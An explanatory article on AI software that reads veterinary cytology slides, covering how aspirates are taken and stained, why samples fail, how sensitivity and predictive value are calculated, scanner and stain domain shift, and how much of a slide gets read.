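# AI cytology reports: when to accept the result and when to check the slide

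## What an AI cytology report is and what relying on it means

Cytology is the diagnosis of disease from loose cells. A vet or doctor draws cells out of a lump or organ, usually through a thin needle, spreads them on a glass slide, stains them, and examines them under a microscope or sends them to someone else who will. Software can now do part of this examination. An AI cytology report ("AI report" for short) is a finding that software produces from images of the cells before any person has reviewed it. Veterinary clinics can buy analysers that return one within minutes, while the animal is still at the clinic.

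Duguid and Coomber (2026) describe one such case. At the first check-up Missy, a two-and-a-half-year-old Staffordshire bull terrier cross, had with her new owners, the vet found a firm, raised mass on her chest. The vet took a fine-needle aspirate (FNA), a sample of cells drawn out through a thin needle, and scanned the slide in the clinic. Within minutes the software, Vetscan Imagyst AI Masses, flagged mast cells, which pointed to a mast cell tumour, one of the most common cancers in dogs. The vet then asked for a second reading from a clinical pathologist, a veterinarian board-certified in interpreting such samples, who examined the slide remotely and reached the same result. After surgery, microscopy of the removed tissue confirmed a low-grade tumour. Duguid and Coomber both work for Zoetis, which sells the analyser, and companies seldom publish cases that reflect badly on their products,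 so this case illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of its accuracy.

Software analyzed Missy's aspirate, a pathologist read it again, and a laboratory examined the tissue. Only the software's finding was an AI report. Accepting an AI report means acting on it without anyone looking at the cells. Missy's vet instead arranged to have the slide checked, which means that a person looks at the cells under the microscope or on the digital image.

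*Peg's Case* (Clinician's Brief, 2025), an article sponsored by Zoetis, describes a vet who seems to have relied on an AI cytology report without further checks. Peg, an 18-month-old golden retriever, had a hairless lump one centimetre across on her elbow. The AI Masses result was consistent with a histiocytoma, a benign tumour that shrinks by itself, and the vet told the owner during the same visit that Peg didn't need surgery. The article includes no pathologist's review or histology. Peg avoided an unnecessary operation if the report was right, but nothing in the article would have revealed a mistake unless the lump failed to shrink.

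### What loose cells can and cannot show

A needle removes cells from the surrounding tissue, whereas histology uses thin slices of intact tissue, so the reader can see how the cells are arranged and whether they have pushed into neighbouring tissue or blood vessels. Whitbread, Post and Hendrix therefore treat cytology as a guide in *Cytology*, their chapter of the Merck Veterinary Manual. They hold that grading a tumour always requires histology, and that a vet should, if possible, confirm the diagnosis with histology before any complex, expensive or life-threatening treatment.

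For some lumps, an aspirate doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. Fat cells from a lipoma, a common benign fatty lump, look the same as normal body fat, so the diagnosis depends on the vet having put the needle in the middle of the lump. Nobody can reliably tell fibroblasts that are repairing damaged tissue from the cells of a low-grade spindle cell tumour. Many mammary tumours look malignant from their individual cells but turn out to be benign when the tissue is examined. In under 5% of canine mast cell tumours, according to Whitbread and colleagues, most of the cells are eosinophils, another type of immune cell, and very few are mast cells. These limits apply to both pathologists and AI programs, because both have only the cells to work from.

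Clinician's Brief cites a 91% "correlation" between cytology and histology for skin masses. The term is ambiguous, but if it means that the two diagnoses agreed in 91% of cases, software that perfectly copied a good cytologist would still disagree with histology on about one mass in eleven.

Cytology is better at identifying the kind of cell in a lump. Round cells, such as mast cells, lymphocytes, plasma cells and histiocytes, hardly stick to each other, so they come out in large numbers and lie separately on the slide. Epithelial cells, which line surfaces and form glands, come away in clusters or sheets. Mesenchymal cells, from connective tissue, cling together, and the needle collects few of them. A rough answer is often enough, since telling inflammation from tumour growth may settle the next step.

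Traditionally, a vet reads a slide in the clinic for a provisional answer and sends others to an external laboratory, where pathologists give the full interpretation. Whitbread and colleagues recommend staining and examining one slide in-house even when the rest are sent out, partly because it shows the vet whether the sampling was adequate. If an analyser does the in-house reading, some of that feedback is lost unless somebody opens the images.

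### From needle to decision

For AI Masses, the vet aspirates the lump, spreads the material on a slide and stains it with a Romanowsky-type stain, which laboratories also use for blood smears. According to Zoetis' *Getting started with Vetscan Imagyst for efficient cytology results* (2025), the operator then adds immersion oil and a coverslip, enters the body region and type of preparation, and loads the slide into a scanner. A preview appears with a suggested scan area. Zoetis' *Vetscan Imagyst product guides* explain that the operator can accept or edit this area. The scanner then makes a whole-slide image, a high-magnification digital scan of the slide, or at least of the chosen area.

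Software classifies what the image contains. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Clinical Pathology* (Neal, Rudmann and Corps, 2025) explains how developers build this general kind of classifier. Experts label a set of images, and an algorithm uses them to adjust its internal parameters. The finished model is a function, *Y* = *f*(*x*), that takes an image *x* and returns a label *Y* from a list the developers fixed beforehand. If a lump's true diagnosis is missing from the list, the best possible output is that nothing on the list fits.

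Next the operator opens the test, reviews it and selects "Finalize", which moves the report into the patient's test history. Finalizing a report is not in itself a medical check, because the operator may not have opened the images of the cells or known what to look for.

The vet has to decide whether to treat, wait, take another sample or ask a pathologist. Zoetis sells the pathologist's reading as an "Add-on Expert Review", for which the clinic can attach up to three more slides, photographs and the case history. The pathologist may therefore have considerably more to work from than the one slide the software analyzed.

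### Who interprets the cells

Machines that look similar on a clinic's bench do quite different jobs. The instrument in IDEXX Digital Cytology, from a competitor of Zoetis, uses AI to recognise the slide and recommend an area to scan. IDEXX says it "does not interpret the cells on the slide". Under IDEXX's submission instructions, the operator can redraw the area and reject a poor image. A pathologist then interprets the scan and reports within two hours. The clinic receives a pathologist's report, although software partly influenced which cells the pathologist saw.

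Because a person interprets the slides, the service can accept samples from internal organs, joint fluid, and fluid from the chest or abdomen, as well as samples from skin lumps. It excludes bone marrow, cerebrospinal fluid and samples with suspected infectious agents. If a slide is unreadable, for example because it was scanned stain-side down or has too few intact cells, the pathologist asks for another.

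AI Masses does interpret cells, and its range is much narrower. For skin and subcutaneous lumps, Zoetis' *A Comprehensive Cytology Solution* lists six profiles:

- histiocytoma
- mast cell tumour
- plasma cell tumour
- lipoma
- keratin-containing cyst or lesion
- inflammation

The lymph node list has reactive lymphoid hyperplasia (a node swollen by an immune response), inflammation, large-cell lymphoma, and a category for samples of salivary or fatty tissue instead of node. Apart from lipoma, every tumour on the two lists is a round cell tumour, the type that sheds cells most readily into a needle.

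Zoetis' flowchart directs samples from mammary masses, internal organs and masses attached to bone to a pathologist. It does the same for lymph nodes sampled to check whether a tumour elsewhere has spread. Zoetis always recommends expert review for results outside the profiles.

The profiles cover less than half of the skin tumours found in a study, cited by Clinician's Brief, of more than a million dogs at North American teaching hospitals. Lipomas made up 27.4% of the tumours, mast cell tumours 11.0% and histiocytomas 4.8%. These total 43.2%, and plasma cell tumours can add less than three points. Adenomas (14.1%) and papillomas (7.0%) were both more common than histiocytomas, but neither has a profile. The share of actual aspirates that fall outside the profiles is probably smaller, since the profiles include cysts and inflammation and vets may not aspirate an obvious wart. It is still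 large enough that the vet has to consider what the lump is likely to be before the scan.

Zoetis launched AI Masses in the United States in June 2025 and planned to launch it in Britain later that year (Imrie, 2025, *Zoetis adds neoplastic cell screening for AI analyser*). By February 2026, Duguid and Coomber were presenting it to British vets as recently introduced. An AI Masses report contains highlighted cell images, annotated findings and a short summary.

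Zoetis' material is inconsistent about what the report is for. Duguid and Coomber call it a "first-pass indication" and a decision-support tool. *Fast AI-powered cytologic analysis at the point-of-care, for more insights, less worry* (Zoetis, 2025) advertises "in-clinic screening" and, on the same page, help with "in-clinic diagnosis of cases within minutes", and bases its accuracy claim on unpublished company studies. A screening result is meant to be confirmed, whereas a diagnosis ends the enquiry. Missy's vet treated the report as a screen, while Peg's vet, as far as the published account shows, treated it as a diagnosis.

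IDEXX's inVue Dx analyser also interprets cells, but without a slide. The operator puts the sample into a cartridge, and the machine images the cells using several wavelengths of light and fluorescence. IDEXX says users find out within minutes whether the sample is of diagnostic quality, then get results, suggested next steps and a gallery of images. It says the analyser is meant to let vets "diagnose and act on" important cell types during the visit, a stronger claim than Zoetis' description of its result as a first-pass indication.

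IDEXX (2026) announced in January that FNA cytology on the inVue would start with mast cell tumours in dogs, with a controlled rollout in the United States and wider availability during the year. In August 2026, IDEXX was still advertising the function for mast cell tumours. A negative result from this test means only that the software found no mast cell tumour, so every other diagnosis remains open.

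IDEXX also claims on its product page that the analyser shows "up to 20x more cells". According to the footnote, the comparison is based on ear and blood slides, so the claim doesn't apply to samples from lumps.

Both AI Masses and the inVue offer a pathologist's review on request, so the vet has to pick out the reports that need one, and Zoetis may charge extra for it. Neal and colleagues outline a different system for blood smears, in which software gives the clinician preliminary results and a pathologist later reads every sample. IDEXX's pathologists can review the inVue's images without a slide, but a vet who wants to look down the clinic's own microscope needs a conventional smear from the same lump.

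### Counting right and wrong reports

Suppose a group of clinics aspirates 220 skin lumps in dogs, uses software to check the samples for mast cell tumours, and later obtains histology on every lump. The numbers are made up.

| AI report | Mast cell tumour on histology | No mast cell tumour on histology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour flagged | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Tumour not flagged | 4 | 152 | 156 |
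| Non-diagnostic sample | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 172 | 220 |

In this example, the clinics score each reading against histology, the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of diseased samples that the test labels correctly, which is 36 of 40 (90%) among the readable samples. Specificity is the share of disease-free samples that it labels correctly, here 152 of 160 (95%).

Both percentages leave out the 20 non-diagnostic samples, whose cells were too few or too damaged to support any conclusion. Whitbread and colleagues write that a substantial minority of the samples practitioners take are unsuitable for full interpretation. Eight of the 20 dogs in the table had a mast cell tumour. If those eight are counted as tumours the test missed, it found 36 of 48, or 75%, across all the dogs sampled, compared with 90% when only good samples are included. Anyone quoting the 90% ought to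 give the number of samples left out.

Real studies rarely have histology for every case. Peg's lump was not removed, so there was no tissue to examine, and this is true of most dogs whose reports suggest a harmless lump. Researchers can instead compare the software's results with those of pathologists who read the same slides. "Sensitivity" then means agreement with those pathologists, including on slides they got wrong.

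Sensitivity and specificity also describe how the software performs on dogs whose diagnosis is already known, whereas a vet has to judge from the report whether a dog has the tumour. Of the 44 dogs the software flagged, 36 (82%) had the tumour. This share, the positive predictive value, would be lower if mast cell tumours were rarer among the dogs sampled, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

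### Appropriate reliance

Of the 200 readable reports in the table, 188 are right and 12 are wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the 188 and overruling the 12. A vet can err by accepting a wrong report or by overruling a right one.

Accepting all 200 reports produces 12 errors: eight false alarms and four missed tumours. Overruling reports out of general scepticism would add errors. A vet who overruled 20 reports at random would on average correct about one wrong report and reject about 19 right ones, ending up with roughly 30 errors. To reduce the errors, the vet needs some sign, in the sample, the animal or the report, that separates the wrong reports from the rest.

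Checking the slide doesn't commit the vet to accepting or rejecting the AI's result. It provides more evidence but adds a fee or a delay, and the person who checks can also be wrong.

Some errors do more harm than others. If a vet accepts a false mast cell flag, the dog may have unnecessary surgery, though histology on the removed lump should then reveal the mistake. If the vet accepts a report of histiocytoma and the lump is really a mast cell tumour, the tumour stays in the dog and no further test is due. Overruling a correct mast cell report also leaves the tumour in place, while overruling a correct histiocytoma report would have put Peg through an unnecessary operation.

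A clinic cannot judge its reliance on the software by how often its vets agree with it. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show automation bias, which is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow computer output even when it is wrong and better evidence is at hand. Suppose the software is wrong in 12 of 200 reports, and two vets each follow it on 188, or 94%. One vet could have overruled exactly the 12 wrong reports and made no errors. The other could have accepted all 12 wrong reports and overruled 12 correct ones, making 24 errors.

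## How sampling, smearing and staining limit the reading

An AI report can be wrong because of what happened to the cells before they were scanned. The vet can damage or lose cells while taking them from the lump, putting them on the slide, or spreading, drying, staining or covering them. A pathologist can decline to interpret a spoiled slide, but software will give it a result like any other slide unless its developers included a way to reject samples.

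### From the needle to the coverslip

For a standard aspirate, Whitbread and colleagues recommend a fine 25-gauge needle on a 10 ml syringe. The vet redirects the needle several times inside the lump under light suction, then releases the suction before withdrawing it. Otherwise, the cells shoot into the barrel and burst. Too much suction also draws blood, which dilutes the sample. A bloody smear is mostly red cells, and the few larger cells often gather at the thin "feathered" edge. A human reader can look there first, but software may have no tumour cells to classify if the scan misses that edge.

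The needle also works without a syringe, because its tip cuts cells loose and capillary action draws them in. Whitbread and colleagues report no general difference in the number of cells collected with and without suction, although the needle alone does much better in the spleen. For lymph nodes, VIN's *Cytology of Lymph Nodes*, an online guide for vets, recommends avoiding suction because it bursts the fragile lymphocytes.

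The whole sample is often a speck inside the needle. The vet takes off the syringe, fills it with air, reattaches it and gently pushes the speck onto a slide. A hard push bursts cells, leaving naked nuclei, which are smudged purple shapes with no cell body around them. Nobody can tell what kind of cell a naked nucleus came from, so the veterinary pathologist Alan Rebar recommends evaluating only cells with a clear outline. A trained reader skips the rest, but a classifier will do so only if its developers trained it to recognize burst cells.

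To make the smear, the vet lays a second slide over the sample and draws it along without pressing, which should leave a layer one cell thick. Pressure bursts cells, and lymphoma cells may burst even under gentle handling. If the sample isn't spread enough, the cells pile up in dark clumps. Whitbread and colleagues accept some thick areas as long as the edges show separate cells. Meichner, in a guide to lymph node cytology, warns that interpreting a thick smear, or one in which most cells have ruptured, can mislead. Cells in a thick area can't flatten, so they look smaller and darker than they should. This matters for software as well as people because cell size helps to distinguish large-cell lymphoma from a node that is only reacting to something.

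The smear then has to dry quickly in air, because slow drying shrinks the cells. A hair dryer helps if it doesn't heat the slide. A properly dried smear keeps for weeks. If a clinic packs slides wet, the cells keep metabolising, swell and rupture, and the red cells turn into streaks of haemoglobin crystals (Vet Times, 2019). Neither a pathologist nor software can make a diagnosis from such a slide.

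Fumes from formalin, the liquid that preserves biopsies, can spoil unstained slides even when the formalin is only in the same room. The British Small Animal Veterinary Association, in *Improving your practice's skills in cytology*, tells clinics to keep the two apart. Cells exposed to formalin take up Romanowsky stains badly and look pale and blurred. A laboratory that knows about the formalin can use a different type of stain, but AI Masses requires a Romanowsky-type stain, so a clinic can't use the software on a slide stained that way.

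Stains also deteriorate with use, and a thick smear needs longer in them than a thin one. Rapid stains, which most clinics use, can hide important details of the nucleus and cell body, especially if the operator doesn't adjust the timing, according to VIN. This is a concern with mast cells, which readers recognise by purple granules that rapid stains sometimes leave pale. Poorly stained eosinophils can be mistaken for neutrophils, which would make a sample typical of allergy look typical of infection. A person who notices a pale slide can put it back in the stain, or soak an overstained one in alcohol, but software can only work from the image it is given.

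The coverslip goes on last, and any air or dust trapped under it leaves rings, specks and blurred patches. Someone at a microscope can refocus or move to another area, but the software is limited to the scan.

### Samples that give no answer

Penn and Owens write in *Cytology Unleashed* that 20–30% or more of samples are non-diagnostic, even from skin lumps and lymph nodes, which are easy to reach. Penn and Owens work for Zoetis, which also paid for the article. The figure is based on two older laboratory studies and is about right for dogs.

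In *A Retrospective Study of the Diagnostic Utility of Cytological Samples*, Skeldon and Dewhurst sorted 945 samples that vets sent to a commercial laboratory in the summer of 2007. The laboratory's cytologists rejected 181 (19%). In *The diagnostic utility of lymph node cytology samples in dogs and cats*, Amores-Fuster, Cripps and colleagues (2015) found that 27.2% of 1,274 canine lymph node samples and 14.1% of 199 feline ones were non-diagnostic, usually because cells were absent, broken or scarce.

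Two much larger sets of samples come from a Portuguese laboratory. In *Large-scale epidemiological and diagnostic assessment of canine cytology in Portugal*, Brilhante-Simões, Lopes and colleagues (2025) counted 31.0% of 12,671 canine samples as non-diagnostic. The same group reported a non-diagnostic rate of 33.8% for 3,068 feline samples in *What Comes from Cytology Diagnosis* (2025). These percentages are higher partly because they include "suggestive" samples, which pointed towards a diagnosis without settling it. Of the feline samples, 18.4% were suggestive and 15.4% were inconclusive because of poor material. The 15.4% is the fairer comparison with the 19% that Skeldon and Dewhurst's cytologists rejected.

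| Site | Commercial laboratory, 2007: rejected | Dogs, Portugal: no firm diagnosis | Cats, Portugal: no firm diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin and subcutaneous lumps | 21% | 33.9% | 37.8% |
| Lymph nodes | 30% | 30.2% | 42.1% |
| Internal organs | 22% (abdominal only) | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Body fluids | 4% (joint fluid), 7% (airway washes) | 19.8% | 16.5% |

Fluids do best in all three columns. Samples from skin lumps and lymph nodes, the two sites AI Masses covers, fail at least a fifth of the time. The failure rate in a clinic could be lower, because vets often diagnose easy lumps such as lipomas themselves and send samples from the harder ones to a lab. It could be higher if vets throw out their worst slides before sending the rest.

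Who takes the sample makes a large difference, at least in human medicine. In *The Milan system for reporting salivary gland cytopathology*, a study of 2,156 human cases, 29% of aspirates were non-diagnostic when other doctors took them and 5% when cytopathologists did. Nobody checked the samples on the spot in either group, so experience is the most likely explanation. The type of practice mattered far less in Portugal, where 29.1% of canine samples from veterinary hospitals and 32.1% from medium-sized clinics gave no firm diagnosis.

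All these rates depend on someone deciding that a sample is inadequate, and people disagree about that. Berzina, Terentjeva and Kovalcuka (2022), in *Difference in cytological findings of healthy and conjunctivitis/keratoconjunctivitis affected canine eyes*, took swabs from 40 healthy and 28 diseased dogs' eyes. Two people read the same slides without knowing which eyes were diseased. One had learned eye cytology mostly from books and pictures, while the other had completed a residency in clinical pathology and had 16 years' practical experience.

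The less experienced reader judged 1 of 40 samples from healthy eyes inadequate, and the trained reader judged 9 of 40 inadequate. For diseased eyes, the less experienced reader judged 5 of 28 inadequate and the trained reader 1 of 28, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Both readers used the same counting rule to score the number of cells, but their agreement was no better than chance on healthy eyes (a kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderate on diseased eyes (0.57).

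Berzina and colleagues suggest that healthy cells are harder to judge because they come off in sheets, and that textbooks contain few pictures of normal cells. Their study had no third reader to settle who was right, and it used eye swabs rather than needle samples from lumps. Still, the results make it hard to treat "adequate" as a fixed property of a slide. If developers let one person decide which training samples are adequate, the software will learn that person's threshold.

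### Samples that give a wrong answer

A clean, well-stained slide full of cells from the wrong place is more dangerous than an empty one. If somebody notices that a slide is empty, the vet can take another sample, which limits the harm.

A needle aimed at a lymph node can sample the wrong tissue. If the node isn't enlarged, the needle usually collects the fat around it, according to VIN's *The Cytological Evaluation of Canine and Feline Lymph Nodes*. Under the jaw, the vet can hit a salivary gland instead of the node. AI Masses' lymph node list has a category for salivary or fatty tissue, which should catch both mistakes if it works as intended.

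The skin list has no such safeguard. Three of its six profiles can describe a sample that missed a tumour, so the software could classify every cell correctly and still be wrong about the lump. A needle that stops in the fat beside a mast cell tumour collects normal fat, which the software could report as a lipoma. Keratin flakes from the surface of the skin, or from the fingers of whoever handled the slide, can suggest a harmless cyst. If the vet presses a slide against an ulcerated tumour instead of using a needle, the smear usually contains only the inflammatory cells on the surface.

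Whitbread and colleagues write that keratin packed in dense clumps near the centre of the slide probably came from the lesion. Fat has no similar pattern to suggest where it came from.

A "nothing suspicious" report can also be wrong because the needle missed the tumour. Suppose 100 dogs have mast cell tumours, the needle misses the tumour in ten of them, and software recognises 90% of the tumours whose cells reach the slide. The software would flag 81 dogs, and even perfect software would flag only 90. A study that tested the software only on slides containing tumour cells would leave out the ten dogs whose tumours were missed by the needle and measure its sensitivity as 90%.

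It is hard to say how often the needle misses. Skeldon and Dewhurst's cytologists rejected about 22 of the 945 samples, or 2%, because the material wasn't representative. In the salivary gland study, 13.4% of the non-diagnostic aspirates contained only normal tissue. Both figures include only the misses that a reader recognised. Lipoma was the most common specific diagnosis in Skeldon and Dewhurst's study, with 105 samples, but without histology there was no way to tell whether any of that fat came from beside another kind of lump.

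Preparation can also remove the abnormal cells from a sample that reached the lesion. Lymphoma cells burst easily, so rough smearing could in principle destroy many of them and leave the tougher small lymphocytes, making the node look reactive. Debris can instead add a false finding. In the eye study, the less experienced reader reported bacteria in three samples from diseased eyes, but none grew bacteria in culture. Berzina and colleagues note that people mistake grains of dried stain, pigment and ultrasound gel for bacteria.

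### When a clinic's slides look unlike the training images

Software can misread a good smear if its colours differ from those of the slides used to develop the software. A classifier computes its answer from numbers that record the red, green and blue light at each point in the image. Longer staining makes the nuclei darker. *Robust Cell-Level Classification for Liquid-Based Cervical Cytology Using Deep Transfer Learning* (Coskun, Akuner and Kaplanoglu, 2026) explains that a different scanner changes the colour temperature, contrast and noise. The signs of disease appear in the same colours and textures, for instance in how coarse the DNA in the nucleus looks or how deeply the cell body stains. A person can usually allow for an overall tint by comparing cells with their neighbours, but software needs training to do that.

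Training images can be very uniform. *Segmentation of the veterinary cytological images for fast neoplastic tumors diagnosis* (2023) describes a model for skin masses in dogs. Its developers stained the slides with Diff-Quik, a common rapid stain, and photographed areas that a doctor had picked, using one model of microscope and one model of camera. Images from another clinic could differ in all of these ways.

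*A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) reports that models trained on tissue-slide images from one scanner lost an average of 21.7 percentage points of accuracy on images from other scanners. Randomly varying the colours during training cut the loss to 4.75 points, so the models had evidently been relying on colour.

More recent models for cytology have the same weakness. In *LSA*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 20,037 whole-slide images for cervical cancer screening from 18 scanners. They trained nine combinations of existing models on slides from one scanner, then tested them on 1,256 other slides from that scanner and 14,624 from the remaining 17. Accuracy was 77–82% on the familiar scanner and 62–71% on the others. Every combination lost between 8 and 20 points. Since 56% of the slides from the unfamiliar scanners were negative, a program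 that labelled every slide negative would have scored 56%, not far below the worst combination.

The two test sets contained different slides, so differences in preparation or case difficulty may explain some of the loss. The proportion of positive slides was nearly the same in both sets (45% and 44%), so it doesn't explain the loss.

The models' ability to rank slides fell less than their accuracy. The AUC measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen positive slide scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In one combination, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 while accuracy fell from 82% to 64%. This is probably because the new scanners shifted scores up or down together, putting many slides on the wrong side of a fixed cut-off.

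*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a smaller experiment in which Assaad and colleagues tested a model on scanner and smartphone images of the same 100 thyroid slides. The AUC was 0.978 with the scanner and 0.895 with the smartphone. Varying the colours in training raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960. These estimates are rough with only 100 slides, but because the slides were the same, the change of camera is the obvious cause of the initial drop.

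It would seem simplest to recolour new images to match the old ones. When Cai and colleagues tried a standard method of doing this, accuracy on the unfamiliar scanners fell from 67–69% to 59–60%. Their own method instead gives the model practice with many colour styles. They begin with the average lightness *a* of all the pixels on a slide and its standard deviation *d*, which measures how much the lightness varies. They then choose a new average *a*′ and a new standard deviation *d*′, and change each pixel's lightness *l* to

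*l*′ = (*d*′/*d*)(*l* − *a*) + *a*′

One method varies slide colours by treating the two colour channels in the same way and applying the same values across the whole slide, so that its parts still match. A second network learns to imitate these changes, which avoids making a recoloured copy of every slide. With one type of classifier, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar scanners to 73–78%, still 3 to 8 points below accuracy on the familiar scanner.

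The scanner should matter less in a clinic than in these tests, because AI Masses comes with its own scanner. Staining is harder to control, because there are many Romanowsky-type products and each clinic decides how long to stain and when to change the solution. A vet also can't count on the software to show low confidence when the colours differ from those in its training images. *TAM-Chain* (2026), a paper on thyroid cytology, cites several studies in which models made serious errors with high confidence on such images.

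### Preparing cells without a slide

IDEXX's inVue Dx avoids many of these faults. The operator puts the aspirate into a cartridge, so nobody can smear it too thickly, dry it too slowly, use exhausted stain or trap air under a coverslip. IDEXX also advertises that the system avoids stain contamination. If all cartridges and analysers work the same way, the images should vary less between clinics than images of hand-stained slides do.

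However, the vet still has to collect the sample with a needle. Of the samples that Skeldon and Dewhurst's cytologists rejected, 75% had too few cells, 12% weren't representative of the lesion and 5% contained too much blood. These problems, which account for 92% of the rejections, arise mainly when the vet takes the sample. Only the other 8%, which had degenerated, seem to have a problem that a cartridge would often solve. The analyser might make some samples with few cells usable by examining more of the material, but IDEXX's figures on that don't cover lumps.

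Doing without a slide also has drawbacks. Another laboratory can read a dried smear weeks later, and a poor stain can be redone. A pathologist who reviews the inVue's images can see only what the machine captured. A vet used to purple-and-blue stained cells may find the images harder to compare with a textbook. A clinic can make an ordinary smear as well, but the needle may not hold enough material for both, in which case the animal has to be sampled again.

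### Checks before reading the AI report

A clinician can judge most of this in about a minute, preferably before seeing the software's answer.

1. Hold the slide up to the light. There should be visible material with a thin area around it. In *Factors affecting the diagnostic utility of canine and feline cytological samples* (2017), which examined 100 aspirates from private vets, only two things made a diagnosis more likely: a smear that looked good to the naked eye and a lesion near the surface.
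2. Look over the whole smear at low magnification, or open the scan and zoom out. Look for plenty of cells in a single layer, including at the edges, and not just blood.
3. Zoom in on several areas. Most cells should have a complete outline, with few naked nuclei.
4. Check the stain. Nuclei should be clearly purple with some internal detail, and there should be no grains of stain or blurred patches over the cells.
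5. Ask whether these cells could explain this lump. Fat, keratin, inflammation or normal tissue from a firm, growing mass may mean that the needle missed, and the vet may need to sample again.

The inVue leaves no slide to inspect, so the vet has to check the image gallery for whole cells and a plausible cell type. The analyser also checks for "diagnostic quality", but IDEXX's product page doesn't define the term.

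Penn and Owens write that tools in the clinic can identify a non-diagnostic sample while the animal is still there. They don't explain how AI Masses would do this, and Zoetis' user guide describes the preview, scan and result but doesn't mention an adequacy check. The details the operator enters before the scan don't record whether the needle reached the middle of the lump, which only the person who took the sample can report.

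## Which part of the slide gets read

Readers examine only part of a smear, even a good one. *A low-cost platform for automated cervical cytology* gives the area of one field of view, the circle visible through the eyepiece, as about 0.3 mm² for a common laboratory microscope with a 40× objective. A smear measuring 2 cm by 3 cm would fill about 2,000 of these fields, so a reader who examines 50 of them has seen about 2.5% of the sample.

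The clinic first chooses which slides to scan. A vet may make several from one lump, but IDEXX accepts at most two per case for its digital service and tells clinics to scan only those that represent the lesion and contain enough intact cells. A person or software can then choose the area to read, or software can read the whole slide.

### When a person chooses the area

The simplest method is to photograph a few fields. TVMDL, a Texas state laboratory, accepts two to ten images per case for its *Cytology (Digital)* service, and some may be pictures of the lump itself. The pathologist can't examine any part of the slide the sender left out.

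In *Impact of photographer experience and number of images on telecytology accuracy* (Brooker, Krimer and colleagues, 2019), a board-certified clinical pathologist and a recent veterinary graduate each took five images of the same 50 archived cases. Another pathologist made a preliminary diagnosis from two images and a final one from all five, and the researchers compared both with the diagnosis from the glass slide. The diagnoses agreed with the glass slide more often when the experienced photographer had taken the images, and more often with five images than with two. Sensitivity and specificity were also higher in both comparisons, but those differences could be due to chance.

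Choosing which fields to photograph is part of the diagnosis, because someone who doesn't know which cells matter may leave them out. A pathologist who receives five sharp pictures of the wrong cells can't tell from them that the important cells are missing.

Region of interest (ROI) scanning gives the reader more context. The system scans the slide at low magnification, scans the regions chosen for close reading (the ROIs) at high magnification, and joins the images in one fairly small file. The reader can see how much material lies outside the chosen regions, but not in enough detail to identify the cells there.

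*Evaluation of Region of Interest Digital Cytology Compared to Light Microscopy* (Blanchet, Fish and colleagues, 2019) tested this method on 60 samples from dogs and cats: 31 malignant tumours, 15 benign tumours or overgrowths of normal tissue, and 14 infections or inflammations. Two blinded clinical pathologists read each case both digitally and by light microscopy. Two other, unblinded pathologists then scored each pair of readings as fully concordant, partially concordant or discordant.

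On average, 92% of the 120 pairs were fully or partially concordant, so the ROI images and the microscope led to different diagnoses in about ten. For the 40 tumours, the two methods gave the same general type in 78 of 80 comparisons (98%). Full concordance was significantly more common for malignant lesions than for benign ones. This may be because a few malignant cells can be enough for a diagnosis, while a benign diagnosis depends partly on finding nothing worse elsewhere on the slide.

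The ROI images may not have caused all the disagreements, because pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which pathologists read tissue sections of canine skin tumours more than once. For round cell tumours, a pathologist's two readings of the same glass slide agreed 82.5% of the time, and a glass reading agreed with a digital one 80.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement between glass and digital readings would therefore have occurred with glass slides alone.

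The choice of cases also affects the measured agreement. In *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis*, a study of human samples, digital and microscope diagnoses agreed in 89.5% of comparisons. Agreement was 95.1% when the researchers excluded cases that readers had already disagreed about at the microscope.

The 92% figure from Blanchet and colleagues is good evidence that a pathologist can usually work from selected regions. It provides little evidence about AI reports, because a pathologist interpreted the cells in every case.

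### How much a sample of fields can miss

Suppose a share *f* of the fields on a slide contains diagnostic cells, and someone reads *n* fields picked at random. Each field has a probability of 1 − *f* of containing no diagnostic cells, so the probability that all *n* fields miss them is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of fields with diagnostic cells | 5 fields read | 10 fields read | 50 fields read | 200 fields read |
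|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The percentages in the table are the chances of missing every diagnostic field. If tumour cells occupy 5% of the fields, a reader who examines ten random fields will miss them 60% of the time, and one who examines fifty will miss them 8% of the time. The reader would need 59 fields to bring the risk below 5%. If the cells occupy 1% of the fields, the reader would need 299.

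When tumour cells fill most of the slide, as they often do with round cell tumours, a few fields are enough. The risk of missing them is highest when blood or inflammatory cells dilute them, or when only one pass of the needle entered the tumour.

The formula assumes that the reader picks each field independently from the whole slide, but people move from one field to the next, and a scanner usually captures one block. Cells from the same part of a lump tend to land together, so a field next to an empty one is likely to be empty too, and reading it adds little.

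The effect can be large. Suppose the 2,000 fields form a grid of 40 by 50, and all the diagnostic cells lie in a 10-by-10 patch near the middle, which is 5% of the slide. Fifty fields scattered at random would miss the patch 8% of the time. The same number of fields in a single 5-by-10 block, placed at random, would miss it 82% of the time.

A skilled reader does much better than either, because clustering also makes the patch easier to spot at low magnification. The reader scans the smear, notices an area that looks different and goes there first. The formula applies to a reader without this skill, so it is useful for showing the risk of checking only a few arbitrary fields but is a poor estimate of a pathologist's error rate.

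When a field contains diagnostic cells, the reader still has to recognise them, and may want to see the same features in several places before naming a tumour.

### When software chooses the area

IDEXX's digital scanner and Zoetis' Imagyst both suggest a scan area, which the operator can change. IDEXX doesn't explain how its software chooses the area. Such software could detect stained material, estimate cell density, and select areas where the cells are numerous but separate. Developers could also train it on areas that experts picked. After the scan, software may narrow the area again before the analysis, using techniques that Neal and colleagues mention for isolating regions of interest and removing artefacts.

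An area can contain many well-spread cells but none that help with the diagnosis. In an inflamed tumour, the most cellular zone may hold mostly neutrophils. The thin edge of a bloody smear, where the larger cells often gather, looks almost empty at low magnification, so software that selects crowded zones may skip it. Software that removes artefacts could also discard a clump of tumour cells that resembles debris.

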